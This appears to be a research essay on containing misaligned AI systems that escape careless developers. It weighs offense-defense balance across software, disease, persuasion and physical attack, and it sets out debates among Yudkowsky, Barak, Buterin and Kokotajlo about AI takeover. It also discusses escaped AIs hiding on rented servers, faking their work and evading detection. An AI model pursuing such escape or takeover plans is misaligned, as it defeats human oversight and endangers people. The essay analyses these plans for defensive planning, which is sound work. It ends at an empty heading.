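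Their work gives a reason to favor hardening over monitoring when money is short. No future AI, however capable, can break into a laboratory machine over the internet if the machine has no network connection, whereas a monitoring system has to improve whenever attackers do. The model also suggests that firms will harden too little, because each ignores the benefit to the firms connected to it. In an example with 200 connected firms, requiring the socially best level of prevention cut expected harm by 39 percent compared with letting each firm choose its own level.

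Reactive containment can still help, because a system that has escaped usually has to take many steps, such as finding computers to run on and earning money, before it can do anything irreversible. Defenders who notice one of those steps can intervene. The proof applies to the final, irreversible step, and it covers the whole sequence only if every earlier step is invisible or too fast to stop.

### Software, disease, persuasion and physical attack

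Most formal work on how AI affects the balance between offense and defense is about software. The results may not carry over to other kinds of attack, which differ in at least three ways that affect how hard they are to defend against. If people can copy a fix freely, protecting everyone takes no more work than protecting one person. If the harm is reversible, defenders get a second chance. If the harm spreads by itself, a single failure can become a large one without further work by the attacker.

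| Domain | Is copying a fix free? | Is the harm reversible? | Does the harm spread by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Nearly, but somebody has to install each copy | Often, if backups survive | Yes, if the attack uses a program that copies itself |
| Disease | Only the design of a treatment; each dose costs money | No, for those who die | Yes, if the disease is contagious |
| Persuasion | A correction is free to copy, but people may not believe it | Partly, since people can change their minds again | Yes, when people repeat what they have heard |
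| Physical attack | No, each shelter or interceptor costs money | No for deaths; slowly for buildings | Usually not |

Software is the most favorable of these domains for defense. One repair can be copied to millions of computers. Defenders can also gain by sharing what they know. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) draws on the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers. Flaws in code are hard to keep secret anyway, and knowledge of them prompts programmers to fix them. By contrast, an army that published a map of its land mines would learn little from outsiders and reveal a lot to its enemies. But when millions of computers run the same program, one unrepaired flaw exposes all of them.

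In biology, a better AI may not make up for a balance that favors offense. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable one may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker model. Careful developers could then be ahead of the careless one and still be unable to counter its system. The problem may grow as models near the limit of what they can do in a field, because the leaders' advantage shrinks and the outcome depends more on the balance between offense and defense.

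Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so there is no result showing that investment by both sides would eventually favor defense against disease. Two of the conditions behind their result for software look doubtful for pathogens. The first is that a defender who fully covers one line of attack is safe from it, but a particular agent may have no treatment. The second is that defenders can cover every line of attack, but an attacker who can design new agents isn't limited to a fixed list. Measures that work against many agents at once, such as filtering the air, avoid the second problem because defenders don't have to guess which agent is coming. Attackers do face an extra obstacle in biology, however, because making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, while launching a cyberattack takes only a laptop, as Murphy and Stone note.

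Persuasion is harder to assess because it is unclear what a fix would be. No update makes a person immune to manipulation, and a rule that blocked every persuasive message would block honest ones too. Christiano worries that some values are easier to argue for than others. If so, aligned systems might not be able to answer every manipulative argument with an equally effective honest one. The flaw-finding model doesn't apply here, because people don't have a finite list of flaws that someone can permanently repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe also left attacks that trick people, such as fraudulent emails, to future work.

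In physical attacks, equal growth on both sides can favor offense without limit. In one standard model of missile defense, the defender spreads its interceptors evenly over the incoming missiles, and each interceptor has the same chance of destroying its target. If that chance is 90 percent and every missile that gets through hits, then an average of one missile hits when there are 10 missiles and 10 interceptors, and 100 hit when there are 1,000 of each. Defenders could escape this pattern only by filling the sky so completely that no path remained open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that interceptors could do this, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They find it more plausible, though far from certain, that swarms of defensive drones could, because drones could hover in one place and coordinate their movements.

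More resources help the defender. With two interceptors per missile, the defender in the larger battle would let through 10 missiles instead of 100, and with three it would let through one. So a rich defender can beat a poor attacker even in a domain that favors offense as both sides grow. This matters for containment because the hope is that careful developers and governments will have far more resources than the misaligned system. The advantage of having more resources is least reliable where harm spreads by itself, since a single successful attack may then be enough.

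*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the overall balance across such domains as unclear and often contentious. An average would be of limited use anyway, because an attacker can choose the domain that is hardest to defend. However, good software defense could also hinder attacks in other domains, including biology, because a misaligned system has to run on computers and would probably need them to order biological materials or contact people it was trying to manipulate. Such defense would do much less against a system that rented its computers legally, or one whose developer had willingly given it everything it needed.

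## Whether one misaligned system is enough for catastrophe

An attacker that can choose the domain that is hardest to defend might not need many resources or any allies. Some people conclude that a single misaligned system would be enough for a catastrophe. Much of the case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who made it in *AGI Ruin* (2022) and again in his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. With some points that others have added, the argument goes roughly like this:

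1. A sufficiently capable system can defeat everyone who opposes it in at least one domain, such as biology or computer security.
2. Winning in one such domain is enough for a catastrophe.
3. The system chooses when and where to attack, so defenders have to be ready everywhere, all the time.
4. It can break laws that defenders obey.
5. Nobody can undo the loss, so defenders never get a second try.

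The argument that one misaligned system is enough for catastrophe has two premises: the system can win somewhere, and a single win is enough. Surprise and lawbreaking are reasons to think the first is true, and irreversibility is a reason to think the second is. The argument requires that the system be able to take control even when capable aligned systems are working against it, not just when nobody opposes it.

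### Whether the system can win somewhere

In Yudkowsky's usual illustration, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, whose products spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. The company could refuse the order or the helper could get suspicious, but Yudkowsky offers the story as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and expects a real one to find a better plan.

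Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, thinks this approach measures the wrong thing. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that the damage a misaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others, so no absolute level of intelligence is enough for catastrophe. He gives the example of North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs. With that arsenal it might well have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak accepts that a lone superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed. If many actors have superintelligence, he expects order to hold as long as the intelligence that people devote to defense dominates that devoted to attack.

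North Korea's example supports Barak's claim that humanity can survive a hostile power much weaker than the rest of the world, but survival is a lower standard than containment. Much richer countries tried for decades to keep North Korea from getting nuclear weapons and failed. They now rely on deterrence, which works because its leader has a country to lose. A misaligned system spread over rented servers might have nothing comparable to lose.

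Barak also expects very large attacks to take disproportionately more resources, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. He draws damage as an S-shaped curve that flattens before extinction, though he has no data to support it. The curve seems plausible for bombs but less obviously right for a contagious disease, which spreads without further work from the attacker, although reaching the last isolated survivors would still be hard.

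If some technology makes devastation easy, having more power than the misaligned system may not help much. Barak discusses this possibility through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which Barak summarizes as the claim that civilization will be devastated by default at some level of technological development. He rejects it because he thinks aligned superintelligences, if they dominate, would discover any such technology first and give people time to prepare. He adds that Bostrom assumed governments had limited ability to prevent devastation, and that the Covid-19 pandemic later showed how quickly they can impose harsh measures. But discovering a weapon first doesn't guarantee that a defense exists, or that anyone will build it in time.

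### Whether one domain is enough

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum calls one step of the argument the "single domain theorem". It holds that the defense fails if the attacker can win in a single domain that is sufficient for takeover. This is true almost by definition, and the open question is whether such a domain exists. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, has said that one domain favoring offense is not by itself a failure, which fits the earlier point that a rich defender can still win in such a domain.

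Accounts of how one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe usually involve a biological attack. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races China and wrongly believes it has aligned its systems. An AI called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world. In mid-2030, it releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a fictional AI kills humanity with an engineered cancer, targeting AI researchers first.

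In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. Yet the same scenario has cancer and aging cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

Buterin estimates that better air could cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, telling infected people immediately that they should quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Measles, among the most contagious diseases known, infects roughly 12 to 18 people per case where nobody is immune, so these measures would bring it down to between 0.7 and 1. An engineered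 disease that infected 40 people per case would still infect about two. Buterin says his numbers are far from the theoretical best, but they assume that nearly everyone adopts all three measures and that none of them weakens the others.

Buterin is just as optimistic about software, because developers could use the same AI tools to find bugs before release. The flaw-finding model in the previous section supports this hope if defenders find and fix nearly everything. His evidence is thin, since it includes a trend line for bug rates that he got from an AI research tool. His better argument is against the scenario itself, which has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. But this doesn't help during the transition. He grants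 that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would find a lot of bugs at first.

To counter manipulation, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. A superhuman persuader would then face a person helped by an analyzer only slightly weaker than itself. Universal adoption would be slow, but he thinks protecting politicians, civil servants and certain company staff may be enough at first.

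Buterin says his biological defenses work only if Consensus-1 does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot hack everyone's defenses at once, and does not dominate the information people receive so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. These conditions partly support the argument he is answering, because success in one domain could help an attacker win in another. An attacker might defeat the air filters by hacking them, or by persuading people that they don't need any.

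He thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail is enough to deter an AI that already has a powerful position, even if humans wouldn't win cleanly. If the AI would lose everything in a failed attack, it gains by attacking only if its chance of success is greater than the value of its present position as a share of the value of total victory. An AI that values its position at 60 percent of victory needs better than a 60 percent chance. An escaped system that expects defenders to shut it down next week has almost nothing to lose, so it might attack at very poor odds. Deterrence therefore works better against a system like Consensus-1 than against a small escaped system, though the escaped system would also be attacking before it had grown strong.

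### What Kokotajlo conceded and what he did not

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agreed that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, by preparing countermeasures quickly enough. He also said the real outcome might be more like a messy war than the scenario's clean strike.

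His disagreement is mostly about whether such a rival would exist. He expects the leading companies to buy, partner with or squash their competitors, until the only superintelligences left are misaligned. These could fund impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop a takeover. Tom Davidson suggested that human experts could draw up their own list of promising defenses and compare it with the AI's. Conspicuous omissions would then be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that employees who noticed something odd could convince enough of their colleagues. He also thinks preventing sudden extinction would not be enough to win. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hacking and still have to face an army of robots built in the United States and China.

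Other participants doubted that people could find the right defenses in time. Abram Demski wrote that a superintelligence's method of killing people would probably be better than any plan humans could think of. That is a fair reason not to rely on blocking one plan at a time, but an aligned superintelligence could also find defenses that no human had thought of. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defenses beforehand. This is compatible with Barak's lesson from the pandemic, because governments may act fast in an emergency and still prepare badly for the next one. A fast response without preparation would be little help against an attack that ends within hours.

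*AI 2027*'s bad ending does not directly test containment, since containment requires aligned systems to do the defending and that ending has none of comparable strength. Kokotajlo's concession matters more here, because even he does not think a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily beat an aligned one close behind it. But he thinks a six-month gap is probably too large, while Davidson thinks six months seems fine because taking over and building physical infrastructure would take years.

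Kokotajlo has since proposed policies that would make such a rival more likely. In July 2026, his AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence to 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Lawfare gives the proposal's title as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Buterin had also favored slowing down and preventing one actor from getting far ahead.

### Surprise, lawbreaking and second chances

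An attacker that can surprise its opponents doesn't have to be stronger than they are, but detection can take away this advantage. Barak points out that somebody who wants an AI's help with a weapon has to succeed only once if the AI's refusal is the only safeguard, but has to go unnoticed every time if somebody is also looking for suspicious requests. The same reasoning applies to a loose system whose plan has many steps. If defenders have an independent 5 percent chance of noticing each step, the system has about an 8 percent chance of completing 50 steps unnoticed, because 0.95^50 is about 0.08. Surprise helps the attacker more when the attack is short, since a plan with only five steps would have a 77 percent chance of going unnoticed.

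Being free to choose when to attack doesn't always help a misaligned system either. A system that is gaining on its opponents benefits from waiting, but one that is falling behind has to attack early or give up its chance.

A loose system's freedom to break the law may be a smaller advantage than it sounds, since criminals have it too and the police usually prevail. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that good AI will stop bad AI, and he likens the defensive systems to police with jurisdiction only over AI systems. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" by making the world less vulnerable. Kokotajlo sees some need for policing as well, noting that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everybody body armor isn't feasible.

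However, the police are far stronger than a murderer, and they survive the crime. Kokotajlo similarly thinks that the most powerful AI systems at any given time must be aligned, but that it is "maybe OK" if less powerful ones are not. He therefore does not claim that any misaligned system would be enough for catastrophe.

Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to having no second chance. He thinks people could learn to align AI if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but they have to get it right on the "first critical try", when a system is first capable of killing everyone. His examples of that capability are absolute rather than relative to what defenders can do, such as being smart enough to build a nanosystem and to get the ingredients through an unwitting helper. Irreversibility doesn't make a defeat more likely, however, and if defenders can block those routes, a system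 needs more ability before it is that dangerous. Defenders then get more chances to learn from failures that people survive.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", argue for resilience, which includes the ability to absorb harms nobody foresaw. They also warn that keeping AI in a few hands can create single points of failure. Resilience is useful against most accidents and crimes. It can also make it harder for a misaligned system to take control of civilization, but it can't reverse that loss of control once it has happened.

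### Numbers instead of superintelligence

Karnofsky thinks an AI could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines a system that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

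If people noticed a revolt early, they could attack the places where most of the servers were, so the copies would need somewhere safe to operate. They might get human allies to rent property for them, or fake their output so that a company believed its servers were doing ordinary work. From a safe place, they could develop weapons and infiltrate other computers.

This is a serious argument against the idea that an AI no smarter than a person must be harmless, but it is weaker when only one developer is careless. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems all over the world coordinate against humanity, including many of those that people try to use for help. He doesn't think a balance of power would then save people, because what matters to him is the total number and resources of AIs versus humans. If most AIs are aligned, the same comparison favors the defenders. Careful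 developers with 20 times the computing power could run 20 times as many equally efficient copies. An escaped system might not have the computers that trained it, and would then have to steal or rent its own.

Yudkowsky would reject the assumption that several superintelligences could check one another. In *AGI Ruin*, he predicts that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and not with humanity, because they could make reliable agreements by reasoning about each other's code and humans could not. This is a strong objection to relying on misaligned systems to check one another, but an aligned defender has no reason to accept such a deal. The objection therefore applies to containment only if the defenders' systems are secretly misaligned too.

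### What each side assumes about speed

The disagreement about relative power is partly a disagreement about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The 2023 essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* starts from the view that an AI able to do science would probably surpass human intelligence by a wide margin "immediately (or very quickly)". One reason, given in *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, is that an AI that improves itself also gets better at making improvements. Yudkowsky points to AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and needs no laboratory, so AlphaZero's speed is weak evidence about how quickly an AI could build weapons.

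Barak also expects fast progress, with superhuman ability in a growing number of areas within a few years of his January 2025 essay. But he expects uneven improvement by many actors in many countries, with no moment when one of them has a superintelligence and the rest have nothing. Buterin expects slower progress and says his arguments get stronger the longer it takes.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described how the speed of AI progress affects the gap between developers. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. For example, if capability doubles every six months, a developer six months ahead always has twice as much capability as the one behind. If capability starts doubling every month, the same six-month lead comes to mean 64 times as much. A sudden leap is the worst case, because whoever makes it first could use it to find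 all the other improvements before anyone else.

Rapid progress widens the lead of whichever system is ahead. In *AI 2027* that system is misaligned, so rapid progress is disastrous. If careful developers lead with aligned systems, rapid progress instead leaves the careless developer's system further behind. The pessimists' case therefore requires both rapid progress and a misaligned system in the lead, either because a careless developer gets there first or because the careful ones fail at alignment.

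### Weaker, equal and far stronger systems

One misaligned system will usually not be enough for catastrophe if it is weaker than the defenders' best system. The defenders can find the flaws it would look for and anticipate most of its plans. The escaped model in the earlier example was in this position, because its developer was some months behind the leaders. The exception is an attack that a fairly weak system can carry out and that no defense can stop. Yudkowsky expects such attacks to become possible for more and more actors, and writes that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Whether they could still do it depends on the defenses the leader put in place during those two years.

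The risk from a misaligned system as capable as the defenders' AI is harder to judge. Such a system would probably struggle to take control if the defenders had most of the computing power and had already hardened important systems, because they could run many times as many copies of similar ability. But it could still kill a great many people by attacking where the defenders were unprepared, and a short attack might be over before their greater numbers had an effect.

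There is little disagreement that one misaligned system is enough for catastrophe if it is far more capable than the defenders' best. Yudkowsky compares people facing such a system to people in the thirteenth century who see the design of an air conditioner and still can't tell why the air comes out cold. Even the optimists agree. Barak says humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, and Buterin writes that defense is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". But they deny that every misaligned superintelligence would get that far ahead. A careless developer would first have to gain a large lead, perhaps by saving the time that others spend on safety, or its system would have to improve very quickly after escaping while the defenders' systems did not.

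### Repeated escapes

Even if the defenders can contain one system, others may follow. If they contain each dangerous system with probability c and n of them escape, the chance that they contain all of them is

P(all contained) = c^n

assuming the outcomes are independent and c stays the same. The earlier example of ten escapes at a 95 percent success rate is one case of this, and the table gives others.

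| Chance of containing each escape | All contained over 10 escapes | Over 50 escapes | Over 100 escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

To have a 90 percent chance of containing all n escapes, the defenders must contain each one with probability c = 0.9^(1/n), which is about 0.99 for ten escapes and 0.999 for a hundred. The failure rate they can tolerate per escape is roughly 10 percent divided by the number of escapes. Only escapes by dangerous systems count toward n, so a chatbot that copies itself to another computer and does nothing harmful there would not add to it.

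The chance of containing an escaped system is unlikely to stay constant. Suppose the chance of failure starts at 5 percent and defenders learn enough from each contained escape to reduce it by a fifth. Their chance of containing ten escapes is then about 80 percent, compared with 60 percent if the failure rate had stayed the same, and it never falls below about 78 percent however many escapes follow. But later systems may also be more capable. If the chance of failure starts at only 1 percent and grows by half with each escape, the chance of containing all ten is about 27 percent. Containing ten weak systems would therefore be little evidence that defenders could contain a much stronger eleventh.

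The outcomes may not be independent either. For a given average success rate, the chance of having no failures is higher if failures cluster. Suppose the defense works either every time or only 90 percent of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The chance of containing any one escape is still 95 percent, but the chance of containing ten is 67 percent, rather than the 60 percent expected from independent outcomes, because the failures are concentrated in the case where the defense is weak. In the extreme case, if there is a 95 percent chance that the defense always works and a 5 percent chance that it never does, the chance of containing every escape is 95 percent, however many there are.

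Defenders can improve their odds by raising c, the chance of containing each dangerous release, or by reducing n, the number of releases. If c is 95 percent, they have a 60 percent chance of containing all of ten releases. Preventing five of those releases would give them a 77 percent chance of containing the other five. To reach 77 percent without preventing any, they would have to raise c to more than 97 percent, which means cutting their failure rate roughly in half.

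## How large a lead careful developers need

Careful developers need a lead long enough to finish preparing before a careless one builds a dangerous system. In recent measurements, the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The gaps between the leading companies are much smaller, sometimes only weeks.

### Time, capability, computing power and copies

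So far, "lead" has meant a lead in time. A lead in capability is the difference between two developers' best systems on a given day, and the speed of progress determines how much time that difference is worth. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer 7 points ahead of a rival has a lead of about six months. If scores rose twice as fast, the same 7 points would be a lead of three months.

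A lead in computing power lets a developer train larger models or run more copies of them. The number of copies also depends on what each one costs to run, and a developer that is behind may have models that are cheaper to run. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The same money would therefore pay for about 45 times as many runs of V4-Pro. However, advertised prices may not reflect the real cost of computing. V4-Pro also did worse than older closed models on a long simulated attack, so extra copies don't fully make up for a weaker model.

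### The lead condition

Careful developers have enough time to prepare if

lead > time to make their system safe + time to build defenses with it + time to put the defenses in place

If these jobs take three, two and six months, the developers need a lead of more than 11 months. A careless developer skips the safety work, so a careful one that is four months ahead and spends three months on safety has only one month left for defense.

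Karnofsky describes a more comfortable case. He imagines a company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years to take special safety measures before there is much chance of anyone else deploying a comparable system. Eleven months of work would fit within the longer leads in that range but not the shorter ones. Karnofsky also assumes that Magma and an international monitoring agency are competent, well-intentioned and trust each other, and he admits the setup is relatively rosy.

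In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma doesn't have to do everything within its initial lead. Once it has good reason to trust its systems, it deploys them widely. They attract customers and resources because people see them as safe, and they help with research on the next generation of systems, which keeps Magma ahead. But each new generation needs its own safety work, so Magma has to meet the condition again each time. If time runs out, he would accept a real risk of deploying a misaligned system only as a last resort, when other developers are about to deploy something more dangerous.

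The condition can be too strict, because some of the jobs can overlap. Software companies can speed up the way they deliver updates before anyone has an AI that finds more flaws, for example. Defenders may also be able to start with a weaker system than the one they fear. If D is the capability needed for defense and A is the capability needed for a catastrophic attack, then

time available = lead + time progress takes to go from D to A

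If A is 7 points above D on Epoch's index, and the careless developer also improves by 14 points a year, the second term adds six months, so a four-month lead gives the defenders ten months. Defense may be harder than attack in some cases, such as when a somewhat weaker model can design a toxic agent whose effects a stronger one can't treat. The second term is then negative, and the defenders have less time than their lead.

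### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models are a useful comparison because nobody can monitor or withdraw them once people have downloaded them. AISI describes the period before open-weight models match closed ones as "preparation time" for defenders. The safeguards in the open-weight models it tested presented few obstacles. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

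From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. To measure the gap in months, Epoch took the best open-weight model on each day and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This rule is generous because an open-weight model could count as having caught up even if its score was a little lower. When Epoch required a higher score, the average gap grew to six months. That is closer to the gap of about seven months that 8 points implies at 14 points a year.

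AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put the gap at five to seven months.

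Newer open-weight models have not closed the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on hacking as of October 2026. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since the summer. The Decoder reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

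The estimated four-month gap could be too small or too large. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores, so the true gap may be larger. But AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of each open-weight model, so it probably underestimated these models slightly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

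These measurements also show only how long ago the leaders had the ability that followers have now, while defenders need to know when followers will reach the leaders' current ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference with another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model scored 60 by the time GLM-5.2 came out.

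The backward and forward gaps are equal if everyone improves steadily at the same rate, but they may differ after a sudden jump. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its measured gap does not predict when, or whether, open-weight models will repeat those gains. Followers might need more than seven months if the jump came from something hard to copy, and less if they can learn from the leaders' published work or outputs.

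### One developer's lead and the group's lead

The leading companies rarely stay ahead of one another for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score on Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch found that 17 more models took the top place from February 2024 to June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Many of these changes were between models from the same company, although The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes them as the lead changing hands 17 times. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 led for a total of 194 days. Going by Epoch's scores and release dates, four successive OpenAI models also led from April to November 2025.

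Some changes in the lead mean very little, because Epoch counts any increase in the score. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, which is about a week of progress and much less than the uncertainty in either score.

The leading companies' models have also been close in hacking ability. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on April 23, was the second to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Based on when the two models became available, Anthropic's lead on this test was less than a month.

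A short lead over another careful developer does not by itself leave the defenders with less time. For containment, the relevant quantity is

group lead = date the first careless developer reaches a capability − date the first careful developer reaches it

Suppose three careful developers reach a capability in months 0, 1 and 3, and a careless one reaches it in month 7. The first developer is only one month ahead of its nearest rival, but the careful developers together have a lead of seven months. To use the full seven months, the first developer has to start defensive work right away and let others benefit from that work. It must also avoid rushing its safety work just because a careful competitor is a month behind. If it rushes, it may release a dangerous system itself while the careless developer is still months away from the capability.

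The group lead is hard to measure because nobody ranks developers by how careful they are. Whether a developer releases its weights is a poor guide, since not all open-weight developers are careless and a company that keeps its weights private may be. Nationality is a poor guide too. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, but both countries may have careful and careless developers. If one of the leading American companies is careless, the group lead could be close to zero even if open-weight models are far behind.

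### What fits into four months

A system's *task horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes half the time. If horizons double at a constant rate, the ratio between the leader's horizon and the follower's is

ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If horizons double every four months, a system with a four-month lead can do tasks twice as long as a follower can. The table shows what a follower's horizon would be when the leader's reaches 20 hours, about the length of AISI's simulated attack.

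| Lead | Ratio of task horizons | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.3 | 15 hours |
| Four months | 2 | 10 hours |
| Six months | 2.8 | 7 hours |
| Seven months | 3.4 | 6 hours |
| Two years | 64 | 19 minutes |

A two-to-one advantage is not very reassuring. A system with a ten-hour horizon will sometimes complete a 20-hour attack, and its operators may be able to let it try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a one-in-five chance of success, the system would have an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. After four months, its horizon would be 20 hours. The leader's horizon would be 40 hours by then, but that would not protect a hospital still vulnerable to the 20-hour attack.

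Defenders therefore have about 120 days to protect the hospital. It can take only days to disconnect a machine from the internet or require a second person to approve large payments, and neither step has to wait for safety work because neither needs a new AI system. Repairing a single program can also fit, since the serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks on average to patch. Software companies usually allow 90 days between discovering a flaw and announcing it, which would leave a month for everything else. Getting the repair onto every computer, or equipping most buildings with air filters, would probably take much longer unless the work had started earlier.

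A security fix that reaches users too slowly can even help a follower. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. The model didn't need to match the best closed models at finding flaws, because the fixes showed where to look.

Defenders can save time by using a new system with restricted access before it is ready for public release. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public, but about 50 partners were already using it to search for software flaws. Restricting access lets defenders start before safeguards against misuse by outsiders are ready. It helps less if the model itself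 is misaligned, because the partners would then be letting a misaligned model work on important software.

### When the careless developer is ahead

If the careless developer reaches a capability first, the lead is negative, and careful developers can't use an equally capable system to prepare. They may still have time if a weaker system is good enough for defense. Suppose the careless developer is two months ahead, and progress from the level needed for defense to the level needed for attack takes six months. The careful developers then have four months to make their weaker system safe and deploy it before the careless developer's system can attack. If defense requires a system as capable as the attacker's, they have to rely on earlier preparations, greater resources, or stopping the release.

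Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about whether an aligned system six months behind a misaligned one could still stop a takeover. Davidson is more optimistic, but his view assumes a slow takeover, so it would not apply to an attack that the misaligned system could carry out as soon as it escaped.

Caution can put a developer behind. Suppose two developers start out level, and the careful one spends an extra three months on the safety of each generation of systems. If it can't do this work while building the next generation, it will be a year behind after four generations. It could avoid falling behind if its rival took the same precautions, or if safety work made its systems useful enough to bring in more customers and computing power.

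Unreleased models make it difficult to know who is ahead. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and it notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable ones. Safety testing can also distort leads measured by release dates. If a careful developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a careless one finishes and releases an equally capable model in June, their releases are two months apart, but the careful developer had a five-month lead and spent three months of it testing.

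Secrecy can also make a lead look longer than it is, because careful developers can compare their own unreleased systems only with a rival's public ones. A careless developer may be running a model internally that is much better than anything it has released, and that model could escape before release. Careful developers who planned around the public models would then have months less time than they expected.

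### Leads in Anthropic's safety policy

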